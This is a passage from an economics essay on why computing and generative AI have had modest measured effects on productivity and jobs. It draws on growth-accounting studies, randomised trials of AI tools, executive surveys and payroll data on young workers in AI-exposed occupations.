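In July 1987, in the middle of the earlier slowdown, Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This is the remark that David answered with the history of the dynamo. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations. The first is that computers were too small a part of GDP and of the capital stock to add much to growth. Crafts's calculation for steam, which multiplies the engines' share of income by the growth of horsepower per worker, works the same way for computers.

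*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that computer hardware accounted for just under 1% of business income between 1974 and 1995 and added 0.18 percentage points a year to growth. Firms must therefore have increased their hardware per hour of work by roughly 18% a year, but this added little to total growth.

### Making computers and using them

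Computing raises output per hour in two ways. Firms that buy computers give their workers more capital, and firms that make computers and chips produce far better machines from the same inputs, which raises TFP in their own industries. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel separate the two effects. The table gives percentage points of annual growth. "Computing" here includes software and communications equipment.

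| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Using computing | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making computing | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Spare capacity and the cost of installing equipment | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

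Making and using computing technology accounted for about half of the 1.5-point acceleration after 1995. Most of the rest came from TFP in firms that did not make computers. Computers probably caused some of that, though growth accounting cannot show whether they did. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, report that information technology gave wholesalers and retailers a substantial boost, partly because they reorganised around it.

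Early estimates attributed more of the acceleration to computing. The San Francisco Fed (2001) published figures by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for the late 1990s alone, in which computing accounts for 0.82 points of a 1.04-point acceleration. After 2000 its contribution shrank while productivity kept growing fast. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, attribute part of the later growth to firms that restructured and cut costs because their profits were under pressure. They thought this was unlikely to keep productivity growing strongly, and growth did later slow.

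Chip technology also improved unusually fast in the late 1990s. Until 1993 the chip industry took three years to shrink its components by 30%, and after that it took only about two. Chip prices fell by 43% a year relative to other prices between 1996 and 2004, compared with 26% a year both before and after. American factories then lost much of this business to foreign ones. By 2012 the share of business output that came from making computers, chips and communications equipment had fallen more than 70% from its peak in 2000, so further improvements in those products added less to American TFP.

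Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, finds that the slowdown occurred in industries that make information technology or use it intensively, and interprets it as a return to normal growth. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf suggest that firms had already made the easy gains by then. A retailer that uses computers to cut its stock, waste and staff can do so only once. Its productivity rises while it reorganises, then levels off until something else changes. By this account, the revival was a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Nine years of growth at 3.06% a year instead of 1.56% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

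### Whether a second wave was on its way

The history of electricity suggests a more hopeful reading, in which the weak years are a delay before further gains. The personal computer appeared around 1980, and productivity gains followed about fifteen years later. Syverson has pointed out that the gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine came in several waves, with a slowdown between them. Phones and constant internet access might likewise raise productivity after another round of reorganisation.

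Byrne, Oliner and Sichel leaned towards this view in 2013. Official price indexes suggested that microprocessors had almost stopped getting cheaper by 2012, which would have meant that progress in the technology was ending. But the economists' own index showed prices still falling by 36% a year between 2006 and 2011. They projected growth in output per hour of 1.8% a year, or about 2.5% if faster progress in computing spread to other industries. The same model gave 0.9% with every assumption at its pessimistic limit and 2.8% with every assumption at its optimistic limit. They conceded that almost all analysts had failed to foresee the major shifts of recent decades.

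### Whether statisticians missed the gains

Many popular products of the 2000s, such as search engines, social networks and online video, cost their users little or nothing. GDP values goods at their market price, so it might have missed much of their benefit. Syverson first calculates how much output would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. Growth in output per hour across the whole economy slowed by about 0.32 percentage points a quarter. Over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, that compounds to 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year ($8,400 per American). Only benefit added since 2004 would count towards this, because people already got more out of older products than they paid for them.

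He then tests the idea in four ways, and the evidence goes against it each time. If digital products hid the growth, countries that make or use a lot of digital technology should have the biggest slowdowns, but he finds no such relationship among OECD countries. Researchers have also tried to value what people gain from the internet beyond what they pay. The largest estimate, which counts the time people spend online, covers about a third of the missing output, and most cover less than a tenth.

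His third test finds that the industries that would have produced the missing output would have needed to raise their output per hour by 363% in eleven years. His last test compares total income with total output, which should be equal. Since 2004 measured income has exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4% of GDP, as it would if firms paid people to make things that they then gave away. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it came from unusually high profits while labour income fell.

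Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf instead correct the errors they can identify. They agree that statisticians understate the output of computing equipment and software, but point out that errors explain a slowdown only if they have grown. These errors mattered more between 1995 and 2004, when the United States made more of its own equipment. Correcting them raises growth more in those years than afterwards, so the slowdown in output per hour becomes slightly larger. About two thirds of industries slowed, including several where measurement is comparatively good, such as manufacturing and retailing.

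Both papers allow for some unmeasured benefit. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf compare free online services with television, which mainly takes viewers' time rather than their money. Such services improve people's lives without raising what firms produce per hour, so living standards probably grew somewhat faster than measured. The three economists judge the improvement too small to make up for the slower growth of market output.

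### Gordon's case that computing mattered less

The economist Robert Gordon thinks that slow growth is the normal condition. In his view, growth from 1920 to 1970 was unusually strong, so the slowdown of the 1970s needs no special explanation, and the revival of 1995–2004 was a one-off. Electricity, running water and the car changed almost everything people did at home and at work, whereas computing mainly changed communication, entertainment and handling information. In a 2012 paper, he asked readers to choose between giving up everything invented after 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets. He expected nearly everyone to keep the plumbing.

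The choice is a vivid way to compare inventions, but it sets ten years of progress against something that took generations to install. It also concerns what people value, which can differ greatly from what raises output per hour. The growth figures are better evidence for Gordon's view. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel accept his argument that computing's contribution after 2004 was back to roughly its level before 1995. They disagree with him about what follows, because a pause between two waves would produce the same figures. The data up to 2015 could not show which view was right. Gordon's view also implies little about AI, which can do kinds of work that earlier computers could not.

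### Computers everywhere, at a small share of income

Weak links may also explain why enormous technical progress had a modest effect. Jones notes that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s. Yet in his chart, information technology's share of US value added stays between 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025. Prices fell fast enough to offset most of the growth in quantity, as one would expect if other inputs were weak links.

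Differences between hardware and software support the same explanation. In the estimates by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, hardware's share of business income rose from 1.0% in 1974–95 to 1.5% in 1996–2004, then fell to 1.1%. Software's share rose from 1.0% to 2.8% and then to 3.8% over the same periods. After 2004, hardware prices fell about 15% a year relative to other prices, while software prices fell only 2%. Spending moved towards software, which improved more slowly, as Baumol's account predicts. People had to write the software, and that work sped up far less than the machines did.

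However, weak links do not explain the timing of the slowdown. If a shift towards slow-moving services had caused it, growth would have held up in a calculation that kept industries at their old sizes. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf recalculated TFP growth with each industry's weight fixed at its 1987 value, and the result hardly changed. Services and other hard-to-measure industries increased their share of the economy by about ten percentage points between 1987 and 2013, but from 2007 their TFP grew faster than that of the well-measured industries. Weak links therefore help to explain why computing added only 0.8 points a year to growth in ordinary times, rather than several, but something else ended the revival.

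### The productivity J-curve

Firms may also have been making investments that the statistics omit. When a company buys software, statisticians count the purchase as investment, but when it pays its own staff to redesign their work around the software, statisticians usually count the wages as a cost and record no output. For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 employees, who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them design new ways of working instead of making goods. They then return to making goods, and the new processes add $400,000 a year to the firm's output.

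| | Before | Each of the two building years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.4m |
| New processes, valued at the goods given up | – | $1.0m | – |
| Output per worker, official method | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |
| Output per worker, processes included | $100,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |

By the official method, productivity falls 10% and then jumps by almost 16%. With the processes included, it holds steady and then rises 4%. That 4% is a return of 20% a year on the $2 million the firm invested, so its TFP has not changed. The official method wrongly counts the fall and the jump as changes in TFP. Plotted over time, the official figures dip and then climb in the shape of a J.

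The pattern appears only if the unmeasured investment comes in a burst. If ten people had to keep redesigning the work permanently, official output per worker would stay too low, but its growth rate would soon be about right.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply this idea to American data in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the paper behind Syverson's lecture. They infer the unseen investment from share prices. When investors value a firm's computing at much more than the firm paid for it, the excess suggests that the firm has also built something the accounts leave out. After adding the unseen assets that go with computer hardware and software, they estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

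That gap in the level of TFP is large, but it explains only part of the slowdown. If all of it had opened after 2004, it would have added about 1.1 points a year to TFP growth, slightly less than the slowdown of 1¼ points that Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf measure. Some of the gap must have opened earlier, when firms were installing computers fastest. Oliner and colleagues find that counting intangible investment makes productivity growth look stronger in the late 1990s and weaker after 2000. Firms probably did make these investments, but productivity growth probably still slowed.

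A theory that predicts bad figures first and good ones later can excuse any disappointment unless somebody says what would count against it. Three findings would:

- Firms that redesigned their work when they bought computers do no better, years later, than similar firms that bought the same computers and changed nothing.
- Share prices fall back to the cost of firms' equipment without any rise in output, which would suggest that the unseen assets were never worth much.
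- Investment in the technology levels off, and official productivity growth stays weak for another decade.

Computing nearly met the last condition after 2004, although firms that moved on to phones and online services may still have been building. Anyone who thinks AI is already leaving the low part of the curve should accept similar tests.

### The falling labour share

Workers' share of American income fell over much of the computing era. Autor and Kausik cite BLS data in which it dropped from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. At the same output per hour, pay in 2019 was about 14% lower than it would have been had the share held. Spread evenly, that takes nearly half a point a year off pay growth. Pay could still rise steadily when productivity grew by 2.8% a year, but at 1.3% the falling share takes away more than a third of the increase. This is a mild form of stagnation (3), and the productivity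 slowdown made it harder on workers.

Economists have not settled how much of the fall automation caused. Autor and Kausik do not estimate how much each of their five leading explanations contributed: new technology, globalisation, changes in market structure (including the rise of a few dominant firms), weaker unions and demographic change. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share rises because machines take over tasks, but the model was not designed to weigh the rival explanations.

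Two comparisons suggest that computers were at most part of the cause. In the data that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel use, which define the share differently, labour received an average of 67.9% of business income in 1974–95, 70.0% in 1996–2004 and 66.1% in 2005–12. Its share was highest in the years when computing added most to growth. In the eleven other rich countries that Autor and Kausik study, the average labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, although their firms bought computers too. Neither comparison rules out automation as a cause, because machines may displace workers many years after firms buy them, and rules on pay and dismissal may have masked the effect in Europe. But if the same technology lowers the share in one country and not in others, institutions or market power must also matter.

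### Computing and demand

Computing did not set off the spiral of layoffs and falling sales that Citrini's essay describes. Unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000, near the end of the strongest five years for computing, when firms were spending heavily on equipment. Demand for that equipment then collapsed along with technology shares, and by 2003 unemployment was about 6%. This shortage of demand came from the end of an investment boom, which was Hansen's worry, rather than from workers losing their wages to machines.

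The economy came closest to stagnating while productivity rose in the years after the dot-com crash, when firms cut costs and jobs were scarce. The Federal Reserve could offset the weakness because interest rates were high enough to cut. It lowered its rate from 6.5% to 1%, and spending recovered, much of it on housing.

The recession that began at the end of 2007 came instead from falling house prices and failing banks. Interest rates soon reached zero, and unemployment peaked at 10%. Computing probably did not cause it, because productivity growth had slowed several years earlier and nothing suggests a sudden wave of automation. Fernald estimates that by 2013 about three quarters of the gap between actual output and its pre-recession trend reflected lower potential output, which is stagnation (2). The remaining quarter was stagnation (1), which more spending could have cured.

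Equitable Growth doubts that the effects of demand can be clearly separated from those of potential output. The decade from 1995 to 2004 was the only one of the past four to combine sustained high demand with fast growth in potential output, and Equitable Growth suggests that strong demand may have produced 30% to 50% of that growth. Firms that are short of staff have more reason to reorganise, as American factories did in the 1920s. One decade is limited evidence, but if the suggestion is right, weak spending caused part of the damage that Fernald attributes to lower potential output.

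## Experiments on generative AI at work

Researchers who study generative AI can choose at random which workers get a tool, so that workers with and without it differ at first only by chance. Economists could not settle with growth accounting whether computers caused the productivity revival of the 1990s, because they could not observe the same firms without computers.

Each experiment measures the average effect of offering one tool, for certain tasks, to the kind of people who took part. The effect on people who actually use the tool can be larger. If access raises a team's output by 6% and only half the team ever opens the tool, the users gained about 12%, provided that access did nothing for the rest.

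Companies often introduce a tool in one office after another, and this staggered rollout allows a similar comparison without random assignment. Economists compare the change in offices that have the tool with the change over the same weeks in offices still waiting for it. The comparison works only if both groups would have changed similarly without the tool. If a firm starts with its most enthusiastic teams, some of the measured gain may come from their enthusiasm.

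### Trials of earlier models

The best-known studies tested AI that is now several generations old. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed the rollout of an assistant that suggested replies for customer-support agents to use. Kevin Cui and co-authors pooled three randomised trials with software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, and Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. METR let experienced programmers pick tasks in projects they knew well, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Imas summarises all these studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based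 productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani tested Argentine adults on a business problem.

| Study | People | AI tool | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | Assistant of the GPT-3 generation | Issues resolved per hour | About 15% more |
| Cui and co-authors | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot, which completes lines of code | Finished code changes | 26% more |
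| Dell'Acqua and co-authors | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | Work within the model's abilities, and beyond them | 12% more tasks done; 19 points worse |
| Otis and co-authors | 640 entrepreneurs | GPT-4 through WhatsApp | Revenue and profit | No significant average effect |
| *Generative AI in Action* | 5,940 new support agents | Assistant from early 2024 | Speed, ratings, repeat contacts | Faster, better rated, no fall in repeat contacts |
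| METR (2025) | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% longer |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | GPT-4.1 | Score on a business task | 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations higher |

In most trials, weaker or less experienced workers gained most. The newer support agents resolved 30% to 35% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. In the Argentine trial, AI closed three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education, although most of the gap returned when everybody worked without it. In the Kenyan study, by contrast, businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15%, and weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. This may be because a support agent needs an answer that somebody else has already found, whereas an entrepreneur has to judge which advice suits the business.

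Speed is also an incomplete measure. Alibaba's customers preferred the faster service, but they came back with the same problems as often as before. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) gave three kinds of task to 128 knowledge workers at an industrial company. AI sped up all three, but quality fell when the task was to acquire knowledge rather than to present it or create something new. The pooled estimate for developers is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6% to 46%.

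The developers in METR's trial expected AI to make them 24% faster. It slowed them down, but afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to distrust any estimate based on people's own reports of the time they save.

### Why METR could not simply repeat its trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then developers had started to use agents, AI tools that carry out whole tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the slowdown found in the first trial has gone, and AI now probably saves developers time.

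The real gain is likely to be larger, because the trial had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

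Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 3 hours in 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps two of those three tasks out of the trial, researchers measure a saving of 1 hour in 16, or about 6%. Developers also told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

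METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids these problems by giving all participants the same task and an AI model. They had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical goal. It had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped compared with working without one.

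Ordinary software work has responded much less to better models. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard studies the weeks in June 2026 when a US export-control order switched off Fable 5. Developers fell back mainly on Opus 4.8, which solves 69% of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with 80% for Fable 5, but other people accepted their code changes at almost the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase in accepted work, although starting to use an agent made a large difference. The study covers only one company's coding tool, and for three of the upgrades the comparison group had just 17 to 27 developers. The result is still plausible, because a reviewer has to read and accept each change, and giving the developer a better model does not give the reviewer more time.

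### From code written to software used

Software is well suited to studying how a gain shrinks between writing code and finishing a product, because online records cover every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They match each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The number of saved code changes rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with all three tools. The table gives the output of developers using all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

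| Lines of code | Files changed | Saved changes | Changes sent for review | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A release is a version that people can install, so seventeen times as much code led to 30% more finished software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

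A surge in new products can benefit consumers even if average quality falls. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. But the thousand best new titles in each category each month were better than before, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25% to 50% more from new books than they used to.

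Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to weak links. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human work that follows is 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. Suppose writing code makes up half the cost of software. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited free code would raise output by only 26% if everybody else's work stayed the same. If the programmers moved to reviewing, testing and releasing, and were equally good at that work, output would be about 2.5 times as high. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on firms moving people to the stages where work piles up.

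Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that work piles up at code review inside companies. They use records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times between 2021 and 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and sent 23% more changes for review. Reviews then took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. Firms resolved only slightly more issues. That increase could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues did not get bigger either, according to a model that predicts how long each one should take.

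Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming each line is as useful as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. The results above also cast some doubt on his estimate, because in the GitHub data, lines of code exaggerated the rise in finished software more than any other measure did.

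### Measuring sales instead of speed

A few experiments measure firms' sales. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 fast-growing startups, all free to use AI, and showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around it. The startups in that group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

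The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a few startups that took off could account for much of the average. This makes the jump from 12% to 90% less surprising. Still, the result suggests that knowing where to use AI matters as much as having it, just as electric motors brought gains only after factories had changed their layout. Managers interviewed at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) similarly said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs.

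The startups that received the information did not want more workers than the others, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment. This is good for the owners, but firms that can double their sales while raising less money would add to the shortage of investment that Hansen feared, although spending on data centres currently raises investment by far more than such firms would reduce it.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments on millions of users at an online retailer. Chatbots for customers raised sales by 16%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. The experiments ran in 2023 and 2024, so today's models might do better.

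### How a task gain shrinks on the way to the economy

If AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30%, and a worker spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on them, the worker saves 2.4 hours, or 6% of the week. The next table shows what this saving would mean for the whole economy, under assumptions chosen only for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's time saved | 30% of a fifth of the week | 6.0% |
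| Time saved by the whole workforce | 40% of workers use AI this way | 2.4% |
| Time that goes into more work | Half of the time saved | 1.2% |
| Work that the next stage can absorb | Two thirds of the extra work | 0.8% |
| Extra output | Labour is 60% of costs, and firms add no equipment | 0.5% |

Hulten's theorem assumes that firms put every saved hour to good use, so it leaves out the two losses in the middle of the table. It would give a gain of 0.6 × 2.4%, or about 1.4%, three times the gain with those losses included. The 2024 forecasts based on the theorem may therefore overstate the early gains, even if they understate how much AI can do.

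What people do with the time they save is the hardest part to observe. Alexander Bick and co-authors surveyed Americans in 2024 and estimated that users of generative AI saved 5% to 6% of their work hours, or 1.4% of hours across all workers. They noted that workers may have taken this time as leisure. If people go home early, output per hour rises but total output does not, and if they rest at their desks, neither changes.

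Extra work also does not always help the next person. Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, found that heavy users of Microsoft's AI performed 21% more actions in programs such as Word and 7% more in email and other communication tools. Somebody has to read the additional documents, and the study did not measure what the extra activity achieved. METR (2026) surveyed programmers separately about speed and about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their managers. A programmer can finish a task five times faster and gain little if nobody would have bothered to do it by hand.

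Some effects that the table leaves out work in the other direction. AI can let people do work that used to wait for a specialist, which removes a bottleneck instead of adding to the queue behind it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) studied 673 IT apprentices at German vocational schools and gave AI to a randomly chosen group, who scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher on tasks beyond their training. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found much the same when 573 consultants attempted data science, though those with ChatGPT still fell short of data scientists and knew no more once they no longer had it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a trial with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, Lakhani and co-authors (2026) found that AI made the ideas of technical and commercial staff more alike.

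### What a control group cannot reveal

A trial compares people with AI to people without it, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If AI lowers prices, or layoffs elsewhere leave customers with less to spend, the measured effect of the tool stays the same. A trial would therefore measure the same gain in an economy entering stagnation (1) as in a booming one.

A gain measured in a trial can also be a transfer from other firms. Some of the customers behind the retailer's 16% rise in sales would otherwise have bought from a competitor, and that part of the rise would disappear if every retailer installed the same chatbot. Gains in market share disappear in the same way in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

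Trials are weak evidence about jobs because the employer usually keeps staffing fixed while the experiment runs. If support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the firm needs 13% fewer support hours. It might dismiss people, shorten the queues or start answering questions it used to ignore. Chen and Stratton follow employment after firms adopt AI agents, and they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers alone, their estimate is less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. They compare adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, so they would miss layoffs at a company that lost customers to an adopter.

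Trials at existing companies cannot measure AI's effect on how many new ones are founded. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares areas of China that are strong in AI with other areas, before and after the release of ChatGPT. It attributes about 410,000 additional new firms to AI over two years, or 6% of all firms founded in that time. Small firms account for the increase, while fewer large ones were founded. Areas strong in AI might have attracted more founders anyway, but if even part of the effect is real, studies of existing workers miss one way an economy puts people back to work.

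The trials also omit the losses of displaced workers, and this omission may matter more. Most trials end within weeks or months, and none of these follows people who lose their jobs, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of their old pay displaced workers recover. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, that share determines whether firms automate too much.

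## Surveys of firms and records of workers

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a slump begins when income moves from workers to owners. To find out whether AI has started this shift, economists survey executives about AI's effects on their firms and track workers' jobs and pay through payroll records, tax records and household surveys.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on sales per employee.

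Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives similar questions at about the same time. The table gives the average effects each group attributed to AI.

| | Four countries, past three years | Four countries, next three years | United States, 2025 | United States, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
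| Sales per employee | +0.3% | +1.4% | +0.6% | +1.8% |
| Employment | about 0 | −0.7% | about 0 | −0.4% |

The American group reported a bigger gain for one year than the other group reported for three, which shows how rough these averages are. Executives chose between broad categories, such as an increase of 1% to 5%, and the researchers converted each category to a number.

Executives' expectations have also changed. In a larger round of the international survey in summer 2026, nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries expected almost no net change in employment over the next three years, though more than 40% expected AI to raise or lower headcount at their own firm.

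Executives in the American survey reported larger productivity gains than their own figures implied. Those at small firms said AI had raised output per worker by 1.7% in 2025, and those at large firms said 2.1%, but their answers about revenue and staff imply gains of about 0.5% and 1%. Baslandze and colleagues suspect a delay like the one the productivity J-curve describes. The gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to those they expected to see in revenue in 2026, which is consistent with a delay. Executives may instead be overestimating the gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Revenue figures for 2026 will help show which explanation is right.

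Firms reported larger gains when they used AI to improve products or reach customers, while using it to cut labour costs had no reliable link with productivity. This is mildly reassuring about jobs, although some of the extra sales probably came from competitors. The surveys don't capture those competitors' losses, because executives at those firms would correctly report that their own AI had no effect.

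The typical firm also invests little in AI. It rents the technology through subscriptions, and additional capital accounts for only about 15% of the productivity gains in the American survey. Most of the investment that now supports demand comes from the few companies that build data centres. If they stopped building, other firms' spending on AI would replace little of that investment.

### Danish workers who kept their jobs

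Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many said chatbots had changed their tasks. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Users reported saving about 2.8% of their working time, and a fall of that size in their hours and earnings would probably have shown up in the records.

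These data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The survey covered only people with jobs, so it could not show whether employers had hired fewer newcomers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company that processes pay for more than 26 million American workers. They include only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compare the groups' employment since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

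Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

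This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, even as departures from exposed jobs became rarer. It is concentrated in occupations where, according to a classification of conversations with Claude, people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work, employment held steady or grew. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would follow that pattern.

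Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The next table shows their main reason for caution. It gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed groups of occupations, at firms in the data since 2018.

| Occupations compared after allowing for | Gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
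|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Differences in interest-rate exposure and home working explain little of the gap, but half of it disappears when the comparison is between occupations with similar numbers of graduates. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work that employers hire graduates for, in which case adjusting for graduate numbers removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap among young people in jobs that don't require a degree supports the second explanation.

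Employment in more and less exposed occupations was also diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The firms in the sample are bigger than average, and manufacturing and wholesaling are over-represented.

### Evidence from other records

Official data contain a similar pattern. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell by 12.4% relative to less exposed industries, and attributes up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of the decline in hiring Tucker measures may have begun before ChatGPT. It also notes that Johnston and Makridis found rising employment in exposed sectors through 2024.

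Two findings are evidence against AI as the main cause. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind by similar amounts around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Young workers depend on new vacancies, so any hiring freeze affects them first. Young Danes have also fallen behind in exposed occupations, but the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI, where it should be largest if AI caused it.

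AI is probably responsible for part of the American gap, but these studies don't show how much. The gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked, which weakens the simplest alternative explanation, that high rates caused it. However, a slowdown in hiring can outlast high rates, particularly if few people leave their jobs and create vacancies.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

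Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They find the same when they include people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results can be true, because a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment figures alone would understate the loss of income.

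### Whether pay has fallen

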